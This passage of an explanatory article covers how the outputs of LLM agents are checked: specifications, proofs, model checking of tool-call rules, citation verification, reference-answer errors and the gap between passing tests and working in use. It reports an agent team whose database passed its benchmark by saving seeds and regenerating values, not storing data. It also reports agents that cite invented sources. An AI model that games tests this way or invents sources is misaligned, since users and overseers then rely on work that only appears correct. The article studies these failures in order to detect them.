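The last version allows only one output for every list of numbers, the correct one. It still permits a function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. With 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so the function would be correct but too slow to be useful. And if the task is to sort customers by age, the statement doesn't specify the order of customers who are the same age.

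A developer can check a statement much as they would check a test suite, by asking the agents to prove that a deliberately wrong program satisfies it. If the agents can prove this for a function that returns nothing, the statement is too weak.

### How faithfully models translate

Agents can also write formal statements, but the published measurements are old and discouraging. On the planning benchmark mentioned earlier, even the best model got the meaning right only about a third of the time. Yet Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations on it were well-formed, so a syntax check would have passed nearly all of them.

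For translation into linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, the survey gives an accuracy of 44.4% for a model working alone and 86.1% when a person helped resolve ambiguities. These figures come from a 2023 tool and a different benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the planning result. Current models are much better at formal mathematics and very probably at translation too, but neither result shows how much better they are. A team that depends on such translations should measure its own error rate.

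Measuring it requires a correct formal version for comparison, and a new kind of task has none. Instead, two agents can translate the same request independently while a program searches for a case where the translations disagree. For the second and third statements about sorting, the search would find the list 3, 1, 3. The user then only has to say whether the output should contain one 3 or two, which is easier than reading a formula. Dantas and colleagues suggest a similar loop that returns the disagreement to the model, though they know of no study of a full version. If both agents misread the request in the same way, the search won't detect the error.

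Some requirements can't be formalised. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a form that must display a warning prominently, since no formula captures "prominent". For such cases, Matsakis has the agent write down its reasoning and the evidence it used, such as the relevant functions and tests. An automatic check then confirms that this record exists and that the evidence hasn't changed since. If it has, the agent must reconsider. The check can't evaluate the reasoning, but another agent can revisit it later. Matsakis also points out that proofs take tokens and time, and that developers won't bother with one if the harm from a mistake wouldn't justify the effort.

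### Programs that come with proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. The programmer or an agent states what must be true before and after each function runs, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets these conditions.

When the bill-splitting function finishes, there must be *n* shares that add up to the bill, and no two may differ by more than one cent. The first faulty version, which lost a cent, fails because the verifier can't prove that the shares add up to the bill. The verifier also reports a possible division by zero, so the agent has to either handle zero people or require *n* to be at least 1. If the agent adds that requirement, the verifier must also prove that no call to the function passes zero.

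A correct version divides the bill in cents by *n* to get a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, then charges everyone *q* cents and each of the first *r* people one cent more. If it does this in a loop, the verifier usually needs a loop invariant, which is a statement of what is true after each round. Here the invariant is that the first *i* shares add up to *i* · *q* + min(*i*, *r*). For $10.00 and three people, this gives running totals of 334, 667 and 1,000 cents. After the last person, the formula equals *n* · *q* + *r*, which is the whole bill. The verifier proves this for every possible bill without testing individual bills.

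Models have become quite good at finding such hints. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, a tool that helps a language model find them, produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in DafnyBench, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. This figure comes from a single study, and because the benchmark supplies the programs and their conditions, it doesn't show how often a model would write the right conditions itself.

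As recently as 2025, proving even trivial facts about a multi-agent program took considerable effort. In *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) built a small marketplace where software agents (not language models) trade through a trusted mediator, and proved in Lean that changing an item in a list doesn't change the list's length. Language models would now find such a proof easily, but the proofs still don't fully cover the program that runs. The source code is translated into Lean for the proofs and into Scala to run. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, while the Scala version represents them as 32-bit integers, where adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives a negative number. No marketplace list will be that long, but a property of large sums of money could be proved in Lean and still fail in the running program. The proofs also don't cover the external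 libraries that the Scala program uses.

Every verified program depends on assumptions of this sort. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code has been proved to meet its specification. The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as described, and that certain start-up code and hand-written machine instructions are correct. Krentsel and colleagues note that a proof that data survive a crash may also rely on a storage device writing them permanently on command, which the device may not do. Such assumptions concern the environment in which the program runs, so no proof about the code can show that they hold.

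### Treating the model as unpredictable

Nobody can prove that a language model will always write a correct answer. But the program that controls when the model may call each tool is ordinary software, and a proof about that program can hold regardless of what the model writes.

The usual method is model checking, where "model" means a simplified description of the system. Suppose a refund can be requested, approved or paid, and the rule is that it must be approved before it is paid. The description lists these states and the possible moves between them. Where the language model makes a decision, the description allows every possible decision. The checker explores every state the system can reach. If the surrounding program blocks the payment tool until an approval is recorded, the rule holds even if the language model calls that tool at every step. If some sequence of moves breaks the rule,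 the checker returns that sequence.

AgentVerify, one of the systems in Dantas and colleagues' survey, checks separate sets of rules for memory, tool calls, calls to outside skills and human approval. The survey rates the evidence for AgentVerify as having a high risk of bias, so its practical value is uncertain, though the principle is sound. Another system, AgentProof, extracts workflows from four common agent toolkits and checks them before they run. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 nodes.

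This only works if the workflow is fixed in advance, and many agents decide what to do next as they go. The alternative is to enforce the rules during the run. Agent-C enforces them as the model writes a tool call, steering it to a permitted call if the original would break a rule about order. In retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results are much better than those in the study mentioned earlier, where blocking unsafe actions left almost no tasks both safe and correct. Offering the agent a permitted alternative may explain the difference, but the two studies used different models and tests.

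These guarantees all concern the order of actions and who may take them, so a workflow can satisfy every rule and still refund the wrong amount.

### Agents working from old information

Agents that share data can also produce a wrong result even when none of them has made an error. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th.

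Khan precisely defines four such problems: an agent may act on stale data, plan to use a tool that has since disappeared, build on another agent's result that is later withdrawn, or cause outside effects in the wrong order. Khan wrote programs that detect each problem in a record of the agents' operations, and proved with Verus that the programs find every case that fits the definition and raise no false alarms. The development consists of 274 machine-checked proof obligations, none skipped. It relies on two basic assumptions and on Rust's locks working correctly.

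This comes close to the sound and complete checker that is impossible in general. It is possible here because the definitions are exact and the record contains everything needed to apply them. The proofs assume that a model always writes the same output when given the same input, which is true of systems that record a model's answers and replay them but not of ordinary use. For ordinary use, Khan claims only that the warnings are right, not that the detectors find everything.

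Khan also verified ways to keep agents from acting on stale data. One locks the shared data while an agent works on them. Another checks, before an agent's result takes effect, whether the data it read have changed, and makes the agent start again if they have. Checking increased token use by about 8% on one workload and added no measurable overhead on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is less clear how often teams need this protection. In three test workloads, agents acted on stale data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, but Khan had designed two of the workloads to produce the extremes. Khan also reproduced a known bug in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, in which one update silently overwrites another, so the problem does occur in real software.

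### Why more agents make proofs harder

When several agents run at once, a checker that explores every state has to consider every combination of their states. One agent with 20 possible states is trivial to check, but ten such agents have 20^10, or about 10 trillion, combined states. Dantas and colleagues describe this as a change in the kind of problem. For a single agent, the time to check a typical rule grows as a power of the size of the agent's description. For several agents described separately, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

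It is even harder to answer questions about strategy, such as whether two agents together can guarantee that a task gets done whatever the others do. If the agents remember everything that has happened but can't see each other's internal state, no procedure can answer such questions in every case. According to the survey, this describes language-model agents fairly well. But many safety questions don't involve strategy. To find out whether a payment can ever happen without approval, the checker can treat every agent as unpredictable, which also covers any plan two agents might make together. If the system stops after a fixed number of rounds, even questions about strategy can be answered in principle, though the computation may take far too long.

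The standard way to avoid checking all combinations is to give each component a contract that states what it may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output. If every component keeps its contract and the contracts fit together, the whole system has the desired property. Dantas and colleagues found no general framework that does this for arbitrary teams of language-model agents. The two multi-agent studies in their survey, including AgentVerify, instead describe the whole system as a single machine.

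Part of the difficulty is that a language model can't guarantee anything about its output. A program can enforce a contract on that output, but only for properties the program can check. Suppose one agent summarises documents and another writes a report from the summaries. A program can ensure that every summary has fewer than 500 words and cites only documents from a given list. But the report's accuracy depends on whether the summaries are faithful to the documents, and no such contract covers that.

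## Checking against sources, experiments and known cases

A team of agents can follow every rule of its workflow and still write that a drug works when it doesn't. Whether the drug works depends on facts about patients, which nobody can learn by running the agents' code or proving theorems about it. A checker can look for those facts in existing records, such as a clinical trial report, or run a new experiment. Developers can also test the agents on past cases with known answers, but this measures how reliable the agents are in general and can't confirm that a particular new output is right.

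### Checking a cited claim

Suppose a research agent writes, "In a 2021 trial with 400 patients, the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points," and gives a web address as its source. A check of this sentence takes four steps:

1. Split the text into claims. This sentence contains three: the year of the trial, the number of patients and the size of the effect.
2. Find the source of each claim. A program reads the address and downloads the page.
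3. Confirm that the source exists. If the page doesn't load, the program looks for an old copy in a web archive.
4. Decide whether the source supports the claim. If the trial report gives 12 points for the highest dose and 5 for the usual one, the agent's sentence is misleading, even though the number 12 appears on the page.

The method goes back to FActScore and SAFE, two earlier systems that split a model's text into single facts and looked each one up.

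Ordinary software can handle the second and third steps. It can also check whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, or whether the source is recent enough. It can split text into sentences too, but splitting a sentence into separate claims requires some understanding of what it means. The fourth step requires judgement, and most systems leave it to an LLM judge.

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only whether the source supports the claim. The trial report itself may be wrong, and a claim it doesn't support may still be true.

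### Sources that don't exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often the third step fails. They tested the web addresses that ten systems, most of them now outdated, cited in answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses didn't work and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so the researchers counted these as invented. They call their rates lower bounds, but they also counted real pages that the archive never saved as invented, which raises the rates.

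The two research agents in the study, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Almost three quarters of the research agents' addresses came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models, so the combined figure doesn't show that research agents are generally worse.

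Invented web addresses are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also ran the program, but it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. For 10% to 20% of addresses, the program couldn't tell whether the page existed, often because of a paywall or a site that blocks automated visitors. The researchers opened a sample of these pages in a real browser and found that most of them existed.

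However, a working link does not show that the page supports the claim. When a link check fails, a model can replace the dead link with any live page on the same topic.

Lawyers who use LLMs may cite cases that don't exist or real cases that don't support their argument. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned an attorney whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with a database of court decisions can find out that a case doesn't exist, but it takes legal knowledge to notice that a real one doesn't support the argument. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that draw on databases of real cases. The tools still gave false answers or misrepresented their sources on 17% to 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024, so current tools may do better.

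### What fixed rules catch

Some developers want to replace the LLM judge with fixed rules, because it is easy to see why a rule gave its verdict. But rules miss whatever their author didn't think of. In a 2026 simulation, a program started each citation at 100 points, subtracted points for old sources, problematic domains and signs of conspiracy content, and rejected any citation that scored below a threshold.

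Of 100 citations, 48 were genuine and 52 were fabricated or came from conspiracy sites. The program rejected 19 of the bad citations and accepted the other 33 along with all the genuine ones, so about 41% of the citations it accepted were bad. Because the program recorded every penalty, the developer could find out why it had accepted them. Fabricated health claims, for example, often passed because they contained none of the signs it penalized. An LLM judge might have caught more of the bad citations, but it would have been harder to find out why it missed the rest.

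The developer wrote the bad citations by hand, and the rules targeted obvious ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real reports. The result still suggests using rules to reject citations for definite reasons and a judge to check the rest.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Research agents do worst at the fourth step. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked the citations in their reports. A program tested the links, and LLM judges decided whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for six of the models.

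| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links will therefore nearly always find a relevant page and may conclude the report is reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors.

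The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including the agent's own comments. The judge also compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence combining facts from two pages could fail against both. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, which is too few to measure its error rate precisely.

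When Onweller and colleagues let agents search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. That is plausible, but part of the drop could come from how the judge treats sentences with several sources, since an agent that reads more pages will probably write more such sentences.

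### Where a research team loses its sources

A fact may pass through several agents before it reaches the report, and any of them can distort it or drop its citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors in three open-source research systems. In each, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

Their method starts with a sentence in the final report that its sources don't support. An LLM judge compares the sentence with everything the orchestrator had received. The error is the orchestrator's if it made the sentence up without any basis in that material, or if it had a basis but lost the citation. If the orchestrator passed the sentence on correctly, the judge repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied it, and so on back to the original web page. Each comparison involves only what one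 agent received, which is much less text than all the sources together.

On 20 research tasks, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit. The agent that made mistakes most often wasn't always the main source of errors in the final report. AI-Q's note-writing agent made a mistake in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, presumably in part because many of the faulty notes never reached the reports. The tracing method also works backward from the report and stops at the first faulty agent, so when two agents got the same sentence wrong, it attributes the error to the later one.

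Most of the errors in AI-Q's reports were missing or incomplete citations, which leave readers unable to check claims that may well be true. About 31% of the errors were claims that an agent had made up. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, made-up claims accounted for 95% of the errors, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit still did about as well as MS-Agent on a general measure of report quality, so that measure would not have revealed the problem.

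Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than those that combined several. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the sources instead of the other agents' notes. The share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each of these figures has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the gains are uncertain.

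The automatic check itself is far from perfect. On 50 sentences, it chose the same label as human annotators in 76% of cases.

### Testing proposals in the laboratory

If nobody has measured whether a new molecule binds to a virus, the answer isn't in any source, so someone has to make the molecule and test it. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how many proposed molecules the researchers tested, who chose them and what the researchers compared them with.

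Swanson and colleagues described the Virtual Lab in *Nature* in 2025. An agent acting as principal investigator led a team of agents with different specialities, with general guidance from a human researcher. The agents had to adapt nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to newer variants of the coronavirus. They chose to start from four known nanobodies and built a procedure that used existing design programs to propose and score mutations.

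The researchers then tested 92 of the resulting mutants. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form. The two most promising, only about 2% of those tested, bound better to one of the newer variants, JN.1 or KP.3, while still binding strongly to the original virus.

Comparing a mutant with the nanobody it came from shows whether the mutations improved binding, but not how much the agents contributed, because they relied heavily on design programs. Measuring the agents' contribution would require comparing their mutants with ones that specialists designed using the same programs without the agents. Binding in a laboratory test is also far from proof that a nanobody would protect a patient.

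Google's AI co-scientist is a team of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In a study of liver fibrosis (scarring), it suggested three kinds of drug target. Drugs against two of them reduced the scarring in small clusters of human liver cells. Gary Peltz of Stanford, who led the study, had picked two other targets himself, and drugs against those didn't help.

Comparing the system's choices with an expert's is a good control, but five targets is a very small sample. If all five had been equally likely to work and exactly two did, there would have been a 30% chance that both were among the system's three.

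The co-scientist also proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists selected candidates from its list, and some of these inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This result reflects the combined judgement of the agents and the specialists. Nobody tested the drugs that the specialists rejected, so the experiment can reveal which drugs were wrongly selected but not which were wrongly rejected.

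### Questions that someone has already answered

Experiments are slow, so developers also test agents on questions whose answers are known to the testers but, ideally, not to the agents. One such question, given to Google's co-scientist, was how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found the answer in the laboratory but hadn't published it yet. The system's top hypothesis matched their finding. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the system had access to an earlier paper by the same team that contained part of the answer.

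Medicine has many solved cases, and Microsoft used such cases to test MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that imitates a panel of doctors. Monitor's *Microsoftova umetna inteligenca uspešnejša od zdravnikov* (2026) reports that one simulated specialist proposes diagnoses, another challenges them and suggests further tests, a third tracks the cost, and a coordinator decides on the next step.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, explain how the test works:

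1. The system gets a short summary of the case that doesn't give away the diagnosis.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A language model acting as gatekeeper answers from the full case report. If the report contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one.
3. When the system settles on a diagnosis, another model compares it with the true one and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

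The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 generalists in an earlier version of the study had worked without textbooks or colleagues. The newer study partly addresses this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases, so access to references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. But the physicians still worked alone, while a hospital would normally bring in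 specialists for such cases.

The simulation has other limits. The gatekeeper has access to the full case when it generates missing test results, so those results may point to the diagnosis more clearly than real ones would. Every case ends in a diagnosis, so the test can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The journal also publishes its cases with the answers, and some may have been in the models' training data. This is less of a concern for the emergency cases, which come from restricted hospital records, and MAI-DxO had a clear lead on those too.

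The simulated patients' health does not change, so the study provides no evidence about treatment or health. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

Researchers at Harvard and the same hospital have already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between a patient's arrival and admission. The researchers tested a single model rather than a team of agents, and it worked from the records of patients whom doctors had treated, so this study couldn't measure its effect on their health either.

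### When the reference answer is wrong

The oracle problem, usually discussed for tasks where nobody knows the right answer, also arises when an expert is sure of a wrong answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as a single agent with web search and its own scripts, solved 49 of the 50.

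Astra's score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the physicists' solutions and the researchers marked them wrong. The physicists then rechecked their work and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, all of those answers matched. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

As agents improve, errors in the reference answers account for a larger share of the cases where an agent and the reference disagree. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and an agent is wrong on 20% of the problems, independently of the reference. When exactly one of the two is wrong, it is the reference in only 17% of cases. If the agent's error rate falls to 2%, that share rises to 72%. Most of the answers rejected by a checker that always treats the reference as correct will then be right.

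The corrections in *TheoPhysEval* may have introduced a small bias. The physicists rechecked solutions that differed from Astra's. If an expert and Astra make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody has a reason to recheck them. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. For the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 reviewed answers were real errors by the model. In the other 148 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty, or the grading program had failed to recognise a correct answer. In one problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, the program gave the model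 no credit for answering *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal.

The physicists repaired or removed faulty questions and replaced the grading procedure. The table shows how this changed the score of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Questions, before → after | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
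| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

The before and after scores aren't fully comparable because the question sets differ. On CritPt, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited problems with their original wording, so most of the gain came from the evaluation procedure, which included reference solutions the auditors had worked out themselves.

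On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They would therefore have missed any faulty reference answer that matched the model's, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Auditors can reduce this bias by also reviewing a random sample of the answers marked correct.

Matching a reference answer doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. An agent that loses a factor of 2 in one line of a derivation and mistakenly gains one in another will still arrive at the right number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from published research in theoretical physics, therefore doesn't treat numerical agreement as proof that an argument is valid. In 43 of its 106 problems, agents have to carry out an analysis under conditions that differ from those in the original paper, so errors that cancelled under the original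 conditions may no longer cancel.

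## Passing the tests and being correct in use

Tests, proofs and reference answers all compare an output with something that people prepared in advance. If those people left something out, an output can pass the comparison and still be wrong in use. In September 2026, Krentsel and colleagues proposed a framework for this problem in software written by agents. It has six parts, shown here for an imaginary program that handles refunds:

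| Part | Meaning | Refund program |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the responsible people want | Customers get back what the shop owes them, and nobody else gets anything |
| Requirements | What someone has written down | Refund any order returned within 30 days |
| Assumed environment | The conditions the check takes for granted | The payment provider answers within two seconds |
| Real world | The conditions in which the program runs | On busy days the provider takes a minute |
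| Implementation | The program itself | The agents' code |
| Evaluator | Whatever accepts or rejects the program | A test suite with a simulated payment provider |

The requirement gap is the difference between the intent and the requirements. For example, if nobody wrote down that a refund must go to the card used for the purchase, a program that sends it to any account the customer names still meets the requirements.

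The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. "Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model. If the program repeats any request that the provider hasn't answered within two seconds, it will never pay twice in tests where the provider always answers in time, but it may do so on a busy day, when answers can take longer.

An evaluation gap exists when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. For example, a refund program that must accept returns on day 30 might reject them but still pass because the tests only cover days 5 and 40.

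A sound proof can close the evaluation gap, but not the requirement gap or the model gap, because it takes the requirements and the assumed environment as premises. If neither includes the card or the slow provider, the proof is still valid but does not cover them.

### Can anyone show that nothing is missing?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can certify in general that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. They say this holds for the requirement gap because people can't state everything they want, change what they want once they see a program at work, and can't judge every situation it might meet.

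In most projects, people can't state everything they want, but this matters less where an official text settles what counts as correct, as tax law does for most of a tax calculation. The claim is also partly true by definition, because in the framework intent has no authoritative written form and anything people write down belongs to the requirements. A gap is therefore always conceivable, but that doesn't show that a particular program has one.

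When people's wishes change, a program should be checked again, but the change doesn't prevent a check from being correct on the day it is done. Krentsel and colleagues accept this, since they don't call it a false acceptance when a program that was acceptable at the time later becomes unacceptable.

People also don't have to judge every situation separately, because one rule can cover infinitely many of them, such as that the shares of a bill must add up to the total. But it is hard to know whether people would stand by the rule in a case they have never considered, which again depends on how much of their intent they managed to state.

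The argument about the model gap is stronger. Reading a description of the environment can't reveal what it leaves out, and a longer description has the same limitation. Testing the program in the real world helps, but large outages and break-ins are too costly or dangerous to stage, and the world keeps changing. For example, a driver update can reduce the memory available to a program that ran well the day before.

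The same is true of any claim about the physical world, such as that a bridge will stand, so the lack of certainty doesn't mean the gap is large. Developers can also narrow it by assuming the worst. For example, a proof that a program never pays twice, even when the provider answers late, repeatedly or not at all, rules out double payments caused by slow answers.

Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for bounded tasks, such as the sum computed by an 8-bit adder. Rewriting an existing program to make it faster falls somewhere in between, because the old program's behaviour shows many of the requirements that nobody wrote down. But comparing the two programs covers only the situations that someone tries. If no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody knows whether the new program can handle one. The old program may also have faults.

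The argument is a good reason to keep checking software after its release, but it doesn't show how often accepted programs turn out to be wrong.

### A key-value store that stored no values

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a team of agents that builds custom key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. A planner proposes a design, a coder implements it, a program tests the code for correctness and speed, and a critic suggests what to try next.

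In one early run, there was no progress for about twelve rounds, and then the store suddenly became about six times faster. It passed the correctness tests, but a human reviewer was surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have looked up saved values.

The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a short seed, which made the following shortcut possible:

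1. When the benchmark wrote a value, the store saved only the 16-byte seed.
2. When the benchmark asked for the value, the store calculated it again from the key and the seed.
3. The test compared the result with the value originally written, and the two were identical.

In the later experiments, the benchmark used 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB in total. Seeds for all of them would take only 4 GB, so a store with 8 GB of memory could avoid slow disk access. But a shop that used this store would lose its customers' addresses, because an address can't be calculated from a key and a seed.

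Krentsel and colleagues find a requirement gap here, because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. The table shows how different repairs would affect this fault.

| Repair | Requirement gap | Model gap | Does the faulty store still pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down that the store must keep any value | Closed | Open | Yes, with the old test values |
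| Test with random values the store can't predict | Open | Closed | No |
| Do both | Closed | Closed | No |
| Prove the store correct under the old requirements and assumptions | Open | Open | Yes |

Testing with random values would have been enough to expose the flaw in this store. The written requirement matters for catching other faulty stores, such as one that might hold random values in memory and lose them when the machine restarts. Liu and colleagues therefore also recommend tests that restart the store or leave it short of memory.

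There may not have been a requirement gap. The sample requirements that Liu and colleagues print include the rule that a read returns the last value written. A store that works for only some values breaks that rule, so if the agents were working under it, the only fault was in the choice of test values.

### What more reviewers can find

The earlier warning about additional reviewers also applies to this store. Reviewers who had only the same requirements and benchmark could truthfully say that the store returned the right values under the stated conditions.

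However, reviewers also bring general knowledge. The human reviewer needed no new document to see that a database should store data, and current language models can recognise this too. Jitskit has an auditor agent that periodically checks the code for violations of unstated rules. In another run, the coder had used each key directly as a position in a list, which works only if the keys are consecutive whole numbers. The auditor wrote a test with scrambled keys, and the replacement without this shortcut was 17% slower. So the warning about additional reviewers applies mainly to facts known only within the organisation, such as which customers may get a refund without a receipt.

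Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested separate reviewers on three small services with 46 planted faults. A model that started without the builder's conversation found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different company did not improve results further. The faults were departures from a written specification, so the experiment mostly concerns the evaluation gap. The separate reviewer also found ambiguities in the specification, which only the people responsible can resolve.

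Even after all the repairs, Jitskit's stores were not ready for real use. They beat the best existing store in all 18 set-ups, by up to 4.6 times, but each speed test lasted only 30 seconds. None reclaimed the space taken up by old data. Several shut down when they reached a fixed size, and one discarded new data in a situation described in a code comment as extremely rare.

### How far test results and use diverge

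Four studies give some idea of how much good test results or higher output matter in practice. Most of their data come from agents and coding tools in general rather than from teams of agents.

METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The patches were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have refused to merge roughly half of the agent patches that had passed the tests, and the agents' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score.

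A refused patch isn't necessarily wrong. Some patches were refused over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human author can usually revise a patch after the first comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the numbers apply to the agents of 2024 and 2025.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that wanted to double its code output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes that someone normally reviews before merging) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise.

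Reverts are an imperfect sign of errors, because somebody has to notice a defect, trace it to a change and undo the change rather than fix it. People at this company were also reviewing code less closely. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays stable. The researchers estimate that pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold with AI use and reverts 1.4-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the data don't show whether they repaired old defects or new ones.

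Merges are also weak evidence of correctness, since a merged change has only passed whatever review was still being done. He et al. conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

Writing more code doesn't produce a proportional increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared over 100,000 developers, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

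| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

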